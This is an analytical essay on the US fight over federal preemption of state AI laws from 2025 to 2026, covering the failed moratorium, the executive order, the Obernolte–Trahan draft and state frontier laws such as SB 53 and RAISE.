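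The 2004 space moratorium kept the Federal Aviation Administration from writing rules to protect the safety of people who pay to fly into space, so that the industry could gain experience first. It restrained a federal agency and did not preempt states. Passengers had to be warned of the risks and consent in writing, and launches still needed a licence to protect people on the ground. The agency could also act after a death or serious injury, whereas the AI moratorium had no similar trigger for regulation. Most people affected by AI, such as rejected tenants, have not agreed to anything, which makes them more like people on the ground than passengers.

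Congress renewed the tax moratorium several times before making it permanent in 2016, and it has extended the space moratorium to 2028. Thierer can fairly take this as a sign that both worked, but it also gave state legislators in 2025 good reason to doubt that a moratorium on state AI laws would end after ten years.

### What Congress has usually done

In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) looked at a wider set of cases, from car emissions to food labels. They found that Congress does not typically override state law without supplying a federal rule. Writing the rule also helps Congress decide which state powers it needs to override.

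Their clearest case of Congress moving against a single state is Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a bill that overrode it and set a far weaker national standard. Congress included that standard even though the food industry was alarmed and most experts opposed Vermont's law. When California began limiting car emissions in the 1960s, manufacturers at first argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania started considering their own rules. Congress then overrode the states but allowed California to seek a waiver, which left the industry with two standards.

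Obsolete calls preemption with no federal replacement "unprecedented", which is too strong because the Internet Tax Freedom Act is a counterexample. Fu and Phillips-Robins are more cautious, saying that preemption "typically" comes with a replacement, and that is accurate. A pause this broad with no federal rule in place of the state laws would have been very unusual.

The moratorium might also have been unconstitutional. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that "regulates the conduct of [the] private actors" involved. This is because Congress can govern people and companies directly but cannot give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court used this principle to strike down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting.

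The moratorium's supporters could point to the same decision, in which the Court approved of the Airline Deregulation Act. That act is also worded as an order to states, but the Court approved of it because in substance it gives airlines a right to set fares and routes without state interference. Section 43201 arguably gave AI companies a similar right. If so, the limit is looser than Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest. But airlines remained subject to a large body of federal aviation law, while AI developers were not subject to any federal AI law, so a court could have ruled either way.

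Tying the pause to BEAD mostly avoided this problem, since Congress may attach conditions to money that states are free to refuse. The Supreme Court's 2012 decision on the Affordable Care Act bars Congress from threatening to withhold so much money that a state has no real choice. A condition on $500 million was very unlikely to break that rule, but a condition on money already promised to the states would have been riskier.

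Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn people who want preemption because they want less regulation, citing criticism that two national regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, slow innovation far more than safety justifies. Pethokoukis makes the same complaint about nuclear power.

### Two AEI articles that disagree

AEI published one article in favor of the moratorium and one skeptical of the whole approach. Pethokoukis didn't write either article, and neither has a byline on its page.

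AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) appeared on 17 June in Exformation, which Thierer cites in later testimony as Will Rinehart's newsletter, so Rinehart is almost certainly the author. He welcomed the House text but would have preferred a moratorium of five years rather than ten. He compared AI law to privacy law, where 19 states have passed their own laws since 2018. An executive at a large technology company once told him that the company could be legally defensible but perhaps never "technically compliant". Colorado's Governor Polis, a surprising ally, now backed a pause of several years while Congress wrote a national law.

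Rinehart plays down the provision's effect. He says it "simply stops states from creating new, AI-only regulations for a while", but the House text would also have stopped them from enforcing the ones they had.

His most interesting claim is that a pause would make Congress act. He argues that members can now avoid hard decisions by pointing to the states, and that a moratorium would take away that "escape hatch". The history that Fu and Phillips-Robins collected suggests the reverse. Congress has tended to act when an industry feared a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one, and so was willing to bargain. Carmakers and food companies both turned to the federal government for that reason. A ten-year pause would have removed that fear, leaving AI companies little reason to accept any federal rule before 2035.

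AEI published *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) on 8 July, a week after the vote. Its author is very probably Jim Harper. The writer recalls being in the "mushy middle" on preemption and having written a paper with Geoff Manne, and both details match Harper's signed post *AI Regulation, Preemption, and Democracy* (2024). Harper thinks neither the states nor Congress should regulate AI as such, and that the law should punish bad outcomes whatever tool someone used. He calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term and says it is hard to exclude an ordinary light switch from Colorado's definition.

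Rinehart and Harper agree that the state bills were bad but disagree about what should come next. Rinehart wanted the pause so that Congress could write "smart AI regulation". Harper expected federal rules to be no better than state ones and worse in one respect, since they would be "slower and less likely to change with experience". Pethokoukis makes a similar point about NEPA. Harper also does not need to explain what Congress should pass during a moratorium, because he does not want a federal AI law to follow it. He prefers to rely on the common law, the judge-made rules on promises, injuries and property, which are state law but largely the same across the country.

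### What the states could still have enforced

The strongest argument against the moratorium was that, in LawAI's words, it "would have virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and replaced it with nothing". New America's *‘Big Beautiful’ Reconciliation Bill Will Upend States’ Bottom-Up AI Governance* makes the same objection, noting that the provision would have overridden at least a year's worth of state laws with no federal framework in force. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, state legislators and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused supporters of exaggerating the burden of rules and ignoring the harm of having none.

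Supporters of the moratorium replied that many existing laws would still apply to the use of AI, including those against fraud, unfair business practices and discrimination. Thierer wrote in R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that states could even pass new laws, as long as these were "technology-neutral". This is a good answer to anyone who thought no laws would apply to AI for a decade.

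It is hard to tell a general law from an AI law. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* reports "very little agreement among experts" on what "generally applicable" means, so it is often impossible to know which state laws would survive a given proposal. The deepfake laws that many states had already passed are useful test cases. The criminal exemption would have saved many of the bans on deepfake pornography. In political advertising, the moratorium would probably have blocked a disclosure rule that applies only to AI-made images and carries a civil fine, but a rule against all deceptive advertisements would have remained in force.

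It is harder to say whether the moratorium would have covered Tennessee's law on voices. The law protects singers from imitation by any means, which sounds general, but it also makes companies liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to copy people's voices without permission. A court might have kept the first part and suspended the second. A singer could then have sued the person who released a fake song but not the company that sold the cloning tool.

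## State laws and federal preemption after the Senate vote, July 2025 to December 2026

The Senate's 99–1 vote left every state AI law in place, and states continued to legislate. In the first year of Trump's second term, they proposed hundreds of AI measures and passed dozens, on subjects including AI companions, algorithmic pricing and training data, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *Trump's AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025).

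In his July 2025 review of Trump's AI Action Plan, Pethokoukis dismissed this activity, writing that the states were pursuing "regulatory hobbyhorses" while the White House thought about national advantage. He agreed with the plan that no comprehensive set of rules can manage AI, and he mocked "compliance checklists nicked from the social-media wars". He was less firm about consumer protection and bias, saying only that existing law "might" handle them better and that the White House seemed to think so. His review doesn't mention the plan's instruction that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, a milder version of Cruz's condition on broadband funds.

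### Has Pethokoukis changed his mind about risk?

In the same review, Pethokoukis also made the opposite complaint, that the plan ignored superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He worried about "machines that could one day outthink their creators" and act against their wishes. He pointed to proposals for tighter controls on computing power, oversight of data centres and rigorous safety testing, all far more intrusive than anything in Colorado's law. He asked what the Trump version would look like, but did not endorse the proposals.

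Pethokoukis had raised this worry before. An anonymous reader's online digest of his newsletter describes a May 2025 essay in which he urged Washington to start talking to Beijing about what happens after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. In that essay, too, he rejected a pause.

His thinking about federal rules has moved a little more. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials with its hacking abilities. Vice President Vance summoned the heads of the AI companies to ask how small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities could defend themselves. Pethokoukis wrote in a May essay that whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities no longer mattered for policy, because the politics had already shifted. He opposed the approval process the White House was considering. According to the digest, he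 would instead require AI companies to disclose their safety practices and have an independent party verify them, which is the "report card" in the essay's title.

In 2023, Pethokoukis attacked Biden's executive order for making companies share their safety-test results with the government. A mandatory, independently checked report card is at least as demanding, so he now accepts a kind of rule he used to oppose. However, he offered the report card as an alternative to something he liked much less, and according to the digest, he still thinks existing law covers most AI.

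Pethokoukis's forecast changed in the summer. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026), he explained that he had been "deeply skeptical" that government would do much to delay AI because of his experience following social media regulation, AI's potential benefits, political polarization, the Trump administration's inability to carry out a big governance project, and competition with China. But he now wondered whether a slowdown might come anyway, pointing to chief executives' warnings, growing local opposition to data centres, and a letter in which more than a thousand people in the industry asked Washington to help pace frontier AI development. He also noted that forecasters on Metaculus and Kalshi kept pushing back their dates for AGI despite rapid progress, and suggested that they might have expected a deliberate slowdown all along.

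He was not asking for one, and he begins the same passage by saying that he favours continued progress. In September he published *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), which attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to risk and disruption found across the political spectrum. A week earlier he had written an essay titled *Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad*. He has taken catastrophic risk seriously since before the Senate vote, but none of this shows whether he thinks Washington or the states should issue the report card.

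### The defence bill and the executive order

Republicans tried again on 20 November 2025, when they began a last-minute effort to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The Byrd Rule doesn't apply to that bill, so preemption didn't have to qualify as a budget measure. But the bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, which means Democratic support. Four days later, Bullock wrote for LawAI that the sponsors still had not made their text public and that he expected them to fail.

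In early December 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption (Reason, 2025). Blackburn and Hawley again opposed it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, said there were strong reasons to oppose state regulation of AI but doubted that preemption could get 60 votes as a separate bill.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that criticized "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* quotes that phrase with approval. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, a critical commentary from a Washington foreign-policy think tank, says the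 order also took steps to withhold BEAD and other federal money from states with "onerous" laws and called for federal legislation.

An executive order cannot void a state law. The Supremacy Clause covers federal statutes and treaties but not a president's instructions to federal agencies. LawAI, which is critical of the order, writes that it "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Out of Control's *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, a sympathetic newsletter post, makes the same point and calls the order a stopgap until Congress sets a national standard.

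The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates existing law. One possible basis is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine judges have drawn from the Constitution that limits how far states may burden interstate trade even when Congress has not legislated. LawAI gives the example of a state law that imposes heavy duties on out-of-state developers and exempts local ones, which would probably be struck down. But Colorado's law, which the order criticizes by name, treats in-state and out-of-state firms alike. LawAI expects the laws the order mentions, and the best-known state laws on frontier models, to survive this kind of challenge.

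The order also relies on federal agencies that may lack the power to do what it asks. It tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An agency's regulations can override state laws only on subjects that Congress has assigned to the agency, and Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* objects that the commission's authority covers communications companies, not AI developers. The order also tells the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement, which would not bind a court. Tech Policy Press argues that the Commerce Department must lack the power to impose the condition on broadband money, since Cruz had needed a bill to do it. That is suggestive but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

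The order could still deter states from passing AI laws. A legislator in a state that badly needs broadband money might drop an AI bill rather than risk losing a grant and paying for a lawsuit. The order did not deter New York, whose governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a frontier AI law later the same month.

### The White House asks Congress for a law

On 20 March 2026 the White House made seven recommendations to Congress in a four-page document. Its full title, according to Tree of Woe's *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (2026), is *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence: Legislative Recommendations*. Protecting children comes first and preemption last, a sensible order after Blackburn withdrew from the 2025 compromise. The December order had promised that the proposal would not preempt state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own purchases of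 AI, although nothing stops the task force from suing over them. Free State Foundation's *White House to Congress* (2026) welcomed the recommendation on preemption as "exactly what the moment calls for". But express preemption depends on exact wording, and the document leaves nearly all of that to Congress.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House after writing about the early state bills, called it "a thoughtful document" and hoped it would become law. He had recorded an episode of Pethokoukis' podcast just before the document's release. Pethokoukis quoted the praise in his introduction to the episode, *The Age of AI, an update* in *Faster, Please!*, but gave no verdict of his own. The episode covered public pessimism, the risk of government nationalizing AI companies, and the use of audits to hold them accountable.

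After Mythos, the administration also turned to controlling the models themselves. In May, Liccardo complained of a "whiplash-inducing approach". The White House had gone from penalizing states for their safety rules to proposing federal vetting of models, and then backed away from that too. Within weeks, Trump signed an order on frontier AI with a 30-day review period. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, by Hashim, collected the reactions. One analyst thought the review period was a "reasonable compromise", while Ball was fairly confident the order was a mistake.

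By July, Cato Institute (2026) was describing models that had been evaluated, withdrawn and re-released under standards that outsiders could not identify. It concluded that the government might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice but not formally. *Check Before Launch*, from Third Way, a centrist think tank that wants mandatory vetting, also treats a government "standing veto" over new models as the status quo. This is the permission slip that Pethokoukis had warned about in May, but it came from Washington, so preempting every state AI law would not have spared companies from it.

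### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years and impose federal duties on frontier developers. They also released the FRONTIER Act, listed as House bill 9925 in the related sources for the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026). Both drafts rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that would test AI models for dangers.

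A supporter explains the mechanism in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would decide with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts how much risk is acceptable. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to a verifier, which would monitor the risks continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If the verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court.

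| | 2025 House moratorium | Obernolte–Trahan draft |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Three years |
| Federal duties | None | Independent verification for developers of the most powerful models |
| Who sets the standard | Nobody | CAISI, with other agencies and outside experts |
| What happens afterwards | States may enforce their AI laws again in 2035 | States regain their powers after three years unless Congress extends the preemption |

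The draft answers the main objection to the moratorium, at least for frontier models. Its three-year term is also short enough that many legislators who vote for it would still be in office when it expired. AI companies would have reason to keep bargaining, since the state rules they fear could soon return.

Scope is the harder test, because the federal duties apply to the makers of the most capable models and would do nothing for a tenant whose landlord uses screening software. Wherever the preemption reaches further than those duties, it would remove a state rule without replacing it, as the moratorium would have. A preemption limited to frontier safety would avoid this but leave in place Colorado's law, the one businesses complain about most.

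The draft goes further than Pethokoukis' report card, which would have companies publish their practices and have someone check them. Under the draft, the government would define acceptable risk, and an attorney general could ask a court to act against a model. This is not quite a permission slip, because a private verifier would do the testing and the government would have to convince a judge.

Hashim thought the draft might be a deal worth making but expected Washington's dysfunction to kill it. By September, Basu (2026) was describing federal agreement on AI rules as "almost unimaginable this year" in *Washington's AI paralysis*. In 2024 Pethokoukis had called that dysfunction "a big positive" for AI, but two years later it was protecting the state laws from federal preemption.

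### Are the state laws converging?

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. It drops SB 1047's outside audits and shutdown requirement. New York's RAISE Act was tougher at first, but Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and RAISE follows in 2027, according to a Fox News opinion piece. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too.

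*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison published by Pethokoukis' own think tank, AEI, finds that all three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But California gives a developer 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York gives 72 hours. This is a patchwork in the sense of the hiring-software example, but a very light one, since a company that meets the strictest deadline meets the others too.

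The Fox News piece describes California and New York as moving towards an approach that "aligns" state and federal law, which is odd because there is no federal law for them to align with. New York copied California, much as Levine's "Sacramento Effect" would predict. This weakens the complaint that state rules conflict, but strengthens the complaint that Californians are choosing the rules for everybody else.

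On a Hoover Institution podcast in October 2026, Patrick McLaughlin, an economist at the institution, compared state AI laws to the tolls along the medieval Rhine, calling them a "50-state tollbooth problem". His argument applies even if the states' laws become identical, because developers would still face fifty of them. How well the comparison works depends on what each state requires. A merchant paid again at every castle, but a developer that has written one safety framework can send it to all fifty states at very little cost. The comparison would be a good one if every state demanded its own audit.

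These frontier laws come close to the disclosure half of Pethokoukis' report card. According to the digest of his newsletter, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, praised SB 53 over Colorado-style bills as a guest on Pethokoukis' podcast in September 2025. Pethokoukis' own view may be less favorable. His list of "Up Wing", or good, news in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #38* includes a June 2026 *Financial Times* headline about a "Big Tech critic" losing a New York House race. The critic is almost certainly Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE, though listing the headline as good news isn't an argument against the law.

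Colorado's law has had a harder time. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature moved the start date from February to the end of June 2026, and it later revised the law. The dispute has also reached the courts, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from October 2026, calls the state "the test case". Colorado may be a poor test for other states, because the administration's main complaint is about the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the order says could push AI models into giving false answers. California's SB 53 contains no such ban, so a ruling against Colorado on that ground would not affect it.

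States almost everywhere have been moving away from the broad Colorado model since Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill and Texas dropped most of its version. Rules for frontier developers are converging. The remaining differences are mostly in narrower laws on subjects such as companion chatbots, deepfakes and pricing, and they are more likely to affect a small company than OpenAI.

### After the midterms

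Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan argued that voters had backed guardrails in the election and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

Pethokoukis had published *Affordability, Not AI, Is Most Likely to Be the Big 2026 Election Issue* in September. If he was right, Trahan's mandate is weaker than she suggests. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, found that between 55 and 77 percent of adults wanted AI to slow down in five national polls, each worded differently. But those polls measure opinion about AI, and people who want it to slow down can still vote based on grocery prices.

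Pethokoukis' own posts after the election were instead about how businesses were using AI. In *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI* (2026) he described companies struggling to make a powerful technology productive, and in *AI at the Ground-Level for Business* (2026) he advised patience. A law like Colorado's would burden those companies, while SB 53 places no requirements on them.

The election changes what kind of preemption is possible. Some House proposals would set a federal minimum and keep stronger state laws in force, which Parekh calls "a federal floor, not a ceiling". This would protect people in states that have passed no AI laws, but it would do little about the patchwork of state laws, because California and New York could keep adding to it. It would therefore give AI companies almost nothing they have asked for since 2025.

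Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. He has sent mixed signals. In September, Hendrix reports, Trump said "we can put guardrails" on AI while insisting that America stay ahead of China, and his administration rejected calls for a slowdown. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that the administration wants a light touch and sees an opportunity in that, because a bill acceptable to both a Democratic Congress and Trump would have to be light. But there could equally be no bill, because Democrats have little reason to trade state laws they like for weak federal ones and can wait for another president.

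Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the elections could still produce a federal standard. The Obernolte–Trahan bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027 whether or not they do.
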